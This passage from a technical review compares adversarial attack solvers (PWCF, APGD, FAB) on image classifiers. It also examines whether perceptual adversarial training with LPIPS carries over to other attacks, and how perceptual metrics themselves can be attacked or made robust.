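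An earlier test provides even less evidence. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, the 2022 version of the work, reports that PWCF succeeded on every image under both the $\ell_{1.5}$ and $\ell_8$ distances, on an ordinary ImageNet-100 model and on one trained against LPIPS attacks. For the LPIPS-trained model, the budgets were 443.98 for $\ell_{1.5}$ and 0.70 for $\ell_8$, each large enough to change every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture by about 40/255, ten times a typical $\ell_\infty$ budget for such pictures. The paper says that it did not try to choose the most reasonable budgets and puts no weight on the success rates.

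### PWCF and APGD under the standard norms

APGD is a strong alternative to PWCF under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. Liang and colleagues tested both attacks on publicly available, adversarially trained models, using cross-entropy and the margin loss. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower is better for the attack. Under "Both losses", an image counts as broken if the attack succeeds with either loss.

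| Data, norm and budget | Clean accuracy | APGD, margin | PWCF, margin | APGD, both losses | PWCF, both losses | APGD and PWCF combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$, 12 | 73.29% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 94.61% | 81.06% | 81.02% | 80.92% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | 90.81% | 67.71% | 68.20% | 67.33% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
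| ImageNet-100, $\ell_2$, 4.7 | 75.04% | 44.06% | 43.52% | 40.86% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_\infty$, 0.016 | 75.04% | 47.54% | 47.72% | 45.20% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

With the margin loss, PWCF and APGD are never more than 0.54 points apart. PWCF is slightly ahead under $\ell_2$ and APGD is slightly ahead under $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_1$ model has almost no robustness at this budget, so its results can't show which attack is stronger.

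With cross-entropy loss under $\ell_\infty$, PWCF lowered accuracy by only one or two points from clean accuracy, to 88.71% on CIFAR-10 and 73.92% on ImageNet-100. APGD lowered it to 69.44% and 46.78%.

Liang and colleagues recommend combining solvers because the combination always did at least as well as either attack alone. That result is guaranteed, since adding an attack can't reduce the number of images broken, so the size of the gain is more informative. Adding PWCF to APGD lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.40 points in the four rows where APGD left any images unbroken. Adding a second loss to APGD helped more in most cases. On ImageNet-100, it lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points under both norms, compared with the better single loss.

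Settings can also matter more than the choice of solver. In the 2022 version, PWCF with the margin loss left 72.8% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ model, so it was weaker than the gradient-free Square Attack, which left 71.6%. A year later, PWCF left 68.20% on the same model with the same budget.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack package on the same ImageNet-100 model with almost identical budgets, which gives a rough outside check. AutoAttack left the model with 41.0% accuracy under $\ell_2$ and 46.8% under $\ell_\infty$, close to the combined results of APGD and PWCF. The clean accuracies in the two papers differ by 0.7 points, so small differences between the attacks mean little.

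### PWCF and FAB on the min-radius form

For the min-radius form, Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with FAB on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet-100 images. Both models had been trained against LPIPS attacks. A negative difference means PWCF found closer adversarial examples on average.

| Data and norm | FAB, median radius | PWCF, median radius | Mean difference, PWCF − FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
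| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 10.50 | 7.29 | −1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0245 | 0.0252 | 0.0008 |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_1$ | 400.6 | 390.6 | −27.31 |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_2$ | 6.81 | 6.88 | −0.042 |
| ImageNet-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.0009 |

The paper describes PWCF as better on average under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ and comparable under $\ell_\infty$, but the samples are too small to support all of this. For CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$, the difference between the attacks has a mean of 0.019 and a standard deviation of 0.250 across 88 images, so the standard error, about 0.027, is larger than the mean. The $\ell_2$ result on ImageNet-100 is equally uncertain. Under $\ell_1$, PWCF leads by more than three standard errors on both datasets. Under $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet-100, FAB leads by about as many standard errors, although there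 is almost no difference on the typical image.

### Iteration limits and running time

Liang and colleagues showed that APGD and FAB usually need more than 100 iterations per run, AutoAttack's default limit, to find their best result. In the min-radius form, every later improvement lowers the measured radius. Rony and colleagues saw the same with ALMA under LPIPS.

The evidence is weaker for the max-loss form. An attack can keep raising the loss after the model has misclassified an image, but this doesn't change robust accuracy. The number of additional images on which a longer run fools the model is a better measure. In Croce and Hein's $\ell_1$ tests, running about ten times as many iterations lowered one model's accuracy by about 3 points.

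PWCF has iteration limits as well, but its stopping test shows when a run has reached one unfinished.

Liang and colleagues timed the attacks on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, with AutoAttack's default of five runs for APGD and FAB. On the max-loss form, PWCF was about ten times slower than APGD, which gives nearly the same robust accuracy under standard norms. On the min-radius form, PWCF was faster than FAB on average, except under $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, so running time is little reason to avoid PWCF when radii are needed.

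### Tests by other groups

No other group appears to have published a test of PWCF. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison of gradient attacks, covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, including APGD, FAB and ALMA. It leaves out PWCF, LPA and PPGD, and uses only the $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. Some of these researchers developed ALMA and other attacks in the ranking, but none developed APGD or FAB.

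Every attack in the benchmark gets at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, the benchmark records the smallest successful distance that any attack found, and combines these into an ideal attack. It then scores a real attack by

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the model's clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the ideal attack breaks every image, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the curves of robust accuracy for the real and the ideal attack, up to $\varepsilon_0$. If $\rho = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, $A = 0.36$ and $A^* = 0.30$, the score is $0.54 / 0.60 = 90\%$.

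PWCF's $\ell_1$ lead over FAB doesn't make it the strongest $\ell_1$ attack. On three of the five CIFAR-10 models, FAB's original code scored 83% to 89% under $\ell_1$, while the original code for FMN, another min-radius attack, scored 94% to 97%. Rankings from one or two models may also not hold for others. On a model whose defence obscures its gradients, FAB's original code scored 1.4% under $\ell_2$ and APGD's scored 92.8%.

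Scores also varied widely between implementations of the same attack. On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_1$, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and 26% in another library, which used its passes for five random starts instead of one. On ImageNet under $\ell_2$, the original code scored 36.2% with cross-entropy, while a version with the rescaled margin loss scored 95.9%. Given differences this large, the two conflicting results for PPGD are not surprising. Cinà and colleagues also found that no attack averaged 100% for any norm, which supports combining several attacks.

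*MultiRobustBench* (2023) includes LPIPS, along with spatial warps, colour changes and attacks on JPEG compression, but it ranks defences rather than attacks. Its LPIPS score counts an image as broken if either PPGD or LPA succeeds, which is sensible because which of the two is stronger can change.

Two papers from 2026 measure LPIPS only after the attack. Shirian and colleagues ran $\ell_1$-APGD on an ImageNet model and found that capping each change at 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS distance from 0.0155 to 0.0049, while the success rate fell from 89.43% to 85.51%. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) lists LPIPS among nine measures of image quality, and warns that such measures can disagree and that an optimiser can exploit them. Neither paper constrains the attack with LPIPS, so they don't test how well an optimiser can handle an LPIPS constraint.

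So the direct evidence on LPIPS attacks still comes from convolutional networks from around 2020. A more useful test would compare PWCF, LPA and ALMA on current models, using the same LPIPS formula, the same number of passes and budgets close to the measured radii.

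## Whether robustness to a perceptual distance carries over to other attacks

Training a model against LPIPS attacks also makes it more robust to several attacks not used in training, especially spatial warps and colour changes, but does not protect it against a large $\ell_1$ attack. LPIPS is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so a small LPIPS distance doesn't guarantee that two pictures look alike.

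### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues start from an ideal distance $d^*(x, x')$, which measures how different two images look to people. People cannot tell the images apart if $d^*$ is below some threshold, which may vary from image to image. The perceptual threat model, or perturbation model, allows every change below the threshold. It excludes a bright sticker on an object, because people notice the sticker even though they still recognise the object.

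No program can compute $d^*$, so Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS in its place, with a fixed budget, and call this the neural perceptual threat model. They hope that faint noise, slight warps and small colour shifts all have a small LPIPS distance, so that training against one distance covers them all. Across pictures from five kinds of attack, they found that LPIPS distances were similar but $\ell_p$ distances varied widely. Covering all five with $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ would take a budget too large for useful training.

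### What people noticed

To check the substitution, Laidlaw and colleagues briefly showed people pairs of pictures and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They made the altered pictures by running each attack on models trained to resist it.

The table gives the share of pairs that people called different, at three budgets for each attack. People also called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The JPEG attack alters the frequency components that JPEG compression stores.

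| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| $\ell_2$ (2.4, 4.7 and 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv (warps) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv (colour maps) | 14% | 42% | 75% |

Across these attacks and the two LPIPS attacks, PPGD and LPA, the average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs called different. Even the distance computed with a randomly weighted network correlated better than $\ell_2$.

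This correlation compares averages over whole attacks, so it doesn't show that LPIPS is accurate for a single picture. Part of it arises because a larger budget makes any attack more visible and also increases its LPIPS distance. At the same LPIPS budget of 0.5, people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. LPA may have used more of the budget, or it may have found changes that are more visible than their LPIPS distance suggests, and the study doesn't show which.

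### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is adversarial training on images that Fast-LPA alters within an LPIPS budget. PAT-AlexNet measures the distance with a fixed AlexNet, while PAT-self uses the network being trained, so its distance measure changes during training. Training on ImageNet-100 took about five days on four GPUs.

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 at the medium budgets. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model withstands all five attacks on it.

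| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Against $\ell_\infty$ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| Against $\ell_2$ | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT-self | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
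| PAT-AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

PAT more than doubled the best result against all five attacks without training on any of them. The gain comes from greater robustness to warps and colour changes. Against the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and JPEG attacks, PAT-AlexNet is within a point of the $\ell_2$-trained model. The ReColorAdv column is weaker evidence about invisible changes, since people noticed 42% of that attack's changes at this budget.

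On CIFAR-10, PAT-self withstood all four attacks (the same ones as before, without JPEG) on 21.9% of pictures, and PAT-AlexNet did so on 27.8%. A model trained directly on the worst of the four attacks for each picture reached 21.4% and took four times as long to train. PAT-AlexNet was even more accurate under StAdv (64.5%) than a model trained against StAdv (53.9%). Laidlaw and colleagues traced this to the size of the changes used in training: doubling the StAdv budget raised the StAdv-trained model's accuracy to 76.1%.

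The size of the changes to the training images also matters for PAT. Fast-LPA often exceeds its budget. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection to keep the training images within the budget of 0.5, PAT-self's combined accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.9% to 5.8%, and its accuracy against StAdv from 46.4% to 17.9%. Much of the protection on CIFAR-10 therefore came from training beyond the stated budget.

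PAT models also have little robustness to LPIPS attacks. In the ImageNet-100 tests, LPA with a budget of 0.5 reduced accuracy to 2.4% for PAT-self and 1.6% for PAT-AlexNet. The five other attacks are easier to resist because each can make only some of the changes that LPIPS allows. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that nearly every picture vulnerable to an $\ell_2$ or spatial attack was also vulnerable to LPA. This is weak evidence that LPIPS covers those attacks, since an attack that breaks nearly every picture will break most of the pictures that any other attack breaks.

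PAT helped only slightly against random corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects. On ImageNet-100, the increase in error rate under corruption was 37% to 39% of AlexNet's increase for the PAT models, compared with 41% for the $\ell_2$-trained model.

### An ℓ1 attack that breaks both models

Liang and colleagues object that an attack unseen in training isn't necessarily a new kind of perturbation. None of the five test attacks uses an $\ell_1$ budget. They ran APGD with cross-entropy and an $\ell_1$ budget of 1,200 on the $\ell_2$-trained model and on PAT-AlexNet, and both fell to 0% accuracy on ImageNet-100. (Laidlaw and colleagues' medium $\ell_2$ budget is also 1,200, but on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, which makes it 4.7 on the scale from 0 to 1.)

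Liang and colleagues did not test whether people notice these changes, but a rough calculation suggests that a budget of 1,200 allows both nearly invisible changes and obvious ones. Spreading that budget evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture changes each value by 0.008, or about 2/255. People noticed $\ell_\infty$ attacks of that size in only 7% of pairs. The same budget lets an attacker turn 400 pixels from black to white, which has an $\ell_2$ norm of 34.6. That is more than three times the large $\ell_2$ budget, at which people noticed half the changes.

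The $\ell_1$ budget of 1,200 is also large for this model. On 85 ImageNet-100 pictures, the average $\ell_1$ distance to the nearest adversarial example was 408 according to PWCF and 435 according to FAB, about a third of the budget. An attack with a budget this large should succeed on almost any picture, so two scores of 0% can't show which model is more robust. A budget near 400 would have been more informative.

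The result shows that PAT gives no general protection against $\ell_p$ attacks. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that PAT helps against changes people can't see, because some or all of the successful changes may have been visible.

### How sparse the perturbations are

Liang and colleagues explain the failure by the kinds of perturbation that a model meets in training. They compare perturbations by

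$$s(\delta) = \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{\|\delta\|_2} ,$$

which is higher for denser changes. The dense change $(0.02, -0.02, 0.02, -0.02)$ has an $\ell_1$ norm of 0.08 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.04, so $s = 2$. For the sparse change $(0.08, 0, 0, 0)$ both norms are 0.08, so $s = 1$. With $n$ values, $s$ ranges from 1 to $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 388 for a 224-by-224 colour picture. Its square is the effective number of changed values that Shirian and colleagues report.

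The measure also helps to judge visibility. A perturbation that uses the whole $\ell_1$ budget of 1,200 has an $\ell_2$ norm of $1200/s$. To stay within the medium $\ell_2$ budget of 4.7, $s$ must be at least 255, which is equivalent to changing about 65,000 values, or 43% of the picture, by equal amounts. APGD for $\ell_1$ changes a fifth of the values in its first steps and fewer later, so its perturbations are probably sparser than this and have an $\ell_2$ norm above 4.7.

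Liang and colleagues computed $s$ for attacks on 500 ImageNet-100 images. As expected, $\ell_1$ attacks gave the sparsest changes and $\ell_\infty$ attacks the densest. The loss and the solver also affected sparsity, and PWCF's perturbations varied more in sparsity than those of APGD or FAB.

The variety arises partly because a large budget allows many equally good solutions. Suppose an attack on two pixels succeeds once $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \ge 0.6$, and the $\ell_1$ budget is 1. Then $(1, 0)$, with $s = 1$, and $(0.5, 0.5)$, with $s \approx 1.41$, both succeed. The min-radius form can also have several solutions, such as $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0.3, 0.3)$ in this example, but they all have the same $\ell_1$ norm. Liang and colleagues therefore consider the robustness radius a more reliable measure than robust accuracy at a single budget.

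LPIPS attacks produced values of $s$ similar to those of $\ell_2$ attacks. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is why the $\ell_2$-trained and perceptually trained models have comparable accuracy against several attacks. This explanation fits the results for $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and JPEG, but not those for StAdv, where PAT-AlexNet leads by 16 points. The measure $s$ ignores where the changes are, so two attacks with the same $s$ can be quite different. For example, shuffling a perturbation's values among the pixels leaves $s$ the same, even if it turns a shifted edge into scattered noise.

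Replacing the Euclidean length in LPIPS by an $\ell_1$ norm,

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_1 ,$$

changed the sparsity of the perturbations, although the network and its features stayed the same. LPA and PWCF also gave different patterns under the same distance. Liang and colleagues conclude that PAT is likely to have the same trouble with unfamiliar patterns as training against an $\ell_p$ norm. They did not train a model with the $\ell_1$ version, so it remains open whether that would help against $\ell_1$ attacks.

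### Errors that an optimiser can exploit

A perceptual distance can be wrong by being large for pictures that look the same (a false alarm) or small for pictures that look different (a miss). *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) concerns systems that detect attacks by spotting similar queries. It defines an adversarial example on a metric as a pair of inputs whose distance under the intended metric differs from their distance under its approximation, with a larger gap making a stronger example. For LPIPS, the intended metric is human judgement.

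If a perceptual distance rates an invisible change as too large for the budget (a false alarm), the attack can't use that change, and the model may look more robust than it is. The distance can also rate a visible change as small enough to fit the budget (a miss). An optimiser tends to find misses, because visibly changing a picture's content is an effective way to change a prediction.

A distance can have a gradient everywhere and still be useless as a measure of visibility. For example, take the squared difference in average brightness,

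$$d(x, x') = \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_i x'_i - \frac{1}{n} \sum_i x_i \Big)^2 .$$

It is smooth and convex, which is more than PWCF requires. But the distance between the two-pixel pictures $(0.2, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.2)$ is zero, as is the distance between a photograph of a panda and the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. A solver could return the shuffled photograph, which would satisfy the constraint exactly and pass the solver's stationarity test.

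DreamSim, a perceptual distance from 2023, is a more realistic case. It feeds both pictures through three large vision networks and computes $1 - \cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two resulting vectors. This formula has no square root, so it avoids the kink that LPIPS has at the original picture. DreamSim also matched human choices 96.2% of the time on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two pictures was closer to a reference.

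In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) used APGD to change the reference picture slightly so that DreamSim would choose wrongly. The table shows how often DreamSim and LipSim, their hardened alternative, agree with people's original choices. Agreement can fall below 50% because the attack pushes the metric towards the wrong answer.

| $\ell_2$ size of the change | DreamSim | LipSim |
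|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

In a more direct test, changing 500 ImageNet pictures by an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 raised their average DreamSim distance to the originals from 0 to about 0.6, which is typical of pictures with different content. People in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed even larger changes, of $\ell_2$ size 2.4, in only 8% of pairs, so these high DreamSim distances are probably false alarms.

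*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal, 2023) found false alarms in other metrics too. The test used a reference picture and two distorted versions of it. An attack imperceptibly changed the version closer to the reference until the metric rated the other version as closer. Every metric tested was vulnerable to common attacks, including one that changes a single pixel. Warps designed to fool LPIPS also fooled other metrics.

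### Attacks on LPIPS and R-LPIPS

LPIPS has the same weakness, though the published numbers should be interpreted with some care. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (*R-LPIPS*, 2023) attacked it on the human judgements that Zhang and colleagues collected. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, its agreement with people fell by up to 15 points, from 83.5% to 68.4% on distortions produced by neural networks.

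The *R-LPIPS* paper also searches for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value that maximise the LPIPS distance. Nearly every picture in the ImageNet-100 validation set ended up above 0.5, the level the paper treats as visible. The paper describes the changes as nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13/255, and people in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 39% of $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255. Some of these large distances may therefore correctly reflect visible changes. The 0.5 threshold also comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' Euclidean version of LPIPS, whereas the *R-LPIPS* paper uses squared differences.

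R-LPIPS keeps AlexNet fixed and retrains only the channel weights on attacked images. For distortions produced by neural networks, this raised agreement under the strongest attack on LPIPS from 68.4% to 74.8%, while agreement on unattacked images stayed at about 83%. For traditional distortions, agreement under the same type of attack rose by only 2 points, and agreement without an attack fell from 74.6% to 70.9%.

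Ghazanfari and colleagues then replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in PPGD and LPA and attacked the CIFAR-10 PAT models with a budget of 0.5. PAT-AlexNet's accuracy fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. They take this as evidence that R-LPIPS gives stronger attacks, but the same budget allows larger changes under R-LPIPS, because in their own tests its distances are much smaller than LPIPS distances for the same change. They use sample pictures to support their claim that these changes are invisible, but no human study.

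### Distances with a guarantee

LipSim limits how fast the distance can change. It computes features with a network $f$ built to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the features never change by more than the picture does in $\ell_2$. It then scales the features to length 1 and uses the same cosine formula as DreamSim. For any change $\delta$ to a picture $x_1$,

$$|d(x_1 + \delta, x_2) - d(x_1, x_2)| = |\langle f(x_1 + \delta) - f(x_1), \, f(x_2) \rangle| \le \|f(x_1 + \delta) - f(x_1)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2 .$$

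The first inequality holds because $f(x_2)$ has length 1, and the second because $f$ is 1-Lipschitz.

This also gives a guarantee for choices between two pictures $x_0$ and $x_1$. If their distances from the reference differ by $M$, no change to the reference smaller than

$$R = \frac{M}{\|f(x_0) - f(x_1)\|_2}$$

can reverse LipSim's choice. With distances of 0.30 and 0.20 and features 0.4 apart, $R = 0.10/0.4 = 0.25$.

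The guarantees cover only small changes. For the version that agrees with people on 85.6% of unaltered pictures, 62.9% of choices are both correct and guaranteed against changes of size 0.14, but only 11.2% are for changes of size 0.42. The attacks of size 0.5 left agreement at 82.9%, so either the guarantee is very cautious or stronger attacks exist.

The Lipschitz bound ensures that a small $\ell_2$ change can't produce a large distance, but a large change can still produce a small one. A network that returned the same features for every picture would satisfy the bound, and every distance would be zero. An attacker who works within a LipSim budget can make large pixel changes, and only the network's training makes the distance grow when the picture looks different.

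### Robust distances in 2025 and 2026

R-LPIPS and LipSim give up some agreement with people on unaltered pictures. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found that robustness can improve it instead. They started from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and DINO, a network trained on pictures without labels. Their main method trains a new network $\phi$ to keep its features of an attacked picture close to the original network's features of the clean picture:

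$$\min_\phi \ \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta)\|_2^2 \Big] .$$

The table shows how well distances based on the original and the robust networks agree with people. The attacks have budgets of 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 3 for $\ell_2$. BAPPS is Zhang and colleagues' collection of distorted patches.

| Test | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Robust CLIP | DINO | Robust DINO |
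|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS, no attack | 85.1% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| NIGHTS, $\ell_\infty$ attack | 0.0% | 71.8% | 1.1% | 72.2% |
| NIGHTS, $\ell_2$ attack | 0.1% | 70.6% | 1.3% | 73.2% |
| BAPPS, no attack | 69.1% | 74.1% | 71.5% | 74.4% |
| BAPPS, $\ell_\infty$ attack | 0.0% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 23.7% |
| BAPPS, $\ell_2$ attack | 0.0% | 16.5% | 0.1% | 18.2% |

On NIGHTS, robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks carried over almost completely to $\ell_2$ attacks, which the training never used. It carried over less well for a larger CLIP network, which agreed with people 65.4% of the time under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 52.2% under $\ell_2$ attacks. The BAPPS results matter more for a distance that has to limit an attack, because the fine distortions in BAPPS are closer to an attacker's changes than the differences in NIGHTS, such as pose, colour and the number of objects. On BAPPS, even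 the robust networks agreed with people on less than a quarter of the attacked examples.

Robust distances are already useful in filters that compare new pictures with known unsafe ones. When attackers altered unsafe pictures by up to 8/255 per value to make them pass as safe, Croce and colleagues' filter was still right 75% of the time, compared with less than 40% for competing distances. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) studies how to strengthen perceptual hashes, which are short codes for recognising near-copies of a picture. It tests eight existing systems against optimised attacks and ordinary transformations. It also checks whether the added protection makes unrelated pictures match more often, which a test limited to small perturbations would not detect.

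Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2026) propose another distance for ordinary pictures in *A new Image Similarity Metric*. They argue that leading metrics don't match human perception and struggle with distorted textures. Their metric compares textures by Wasserstein distance and colours in a space designed to match human vision. They evaluated it on BAPPS, a fixed set of distortions, which is a weaker test than using pictures an optimiser has chosen to exploit the metric.

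### Attacks that no distance budget covers

Recent work also supports Liang and colleagues' warning against relying on one kind of attack. Kamal and colleagues note that an earlier study of printed ballots used only $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In their own tests, these attacks were not the strongest after printing.

Some attacks aren't required to stay close to an original picture. An unrestricted adversarial example is any picture that people and the model label differently. An attacker can produce one by altering the features inside an image generator, which may change the pose or background while keeping the object recognisable. The result can be far from the original under LPIPS, so PAT gives no particular reason to expect robustness to it.

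Without a distance budget, researchers need another way to check that the picture still shows the right thing. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) compares unrestricted attacks on several classifiers, but because of the cost it includes a user study only for ResNet-50. For the others it relies on automated scores for similarity and image quality. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, lists LPIPS among the standard measures of how visible an attack is, and warns that such measures don't always match human judgement.
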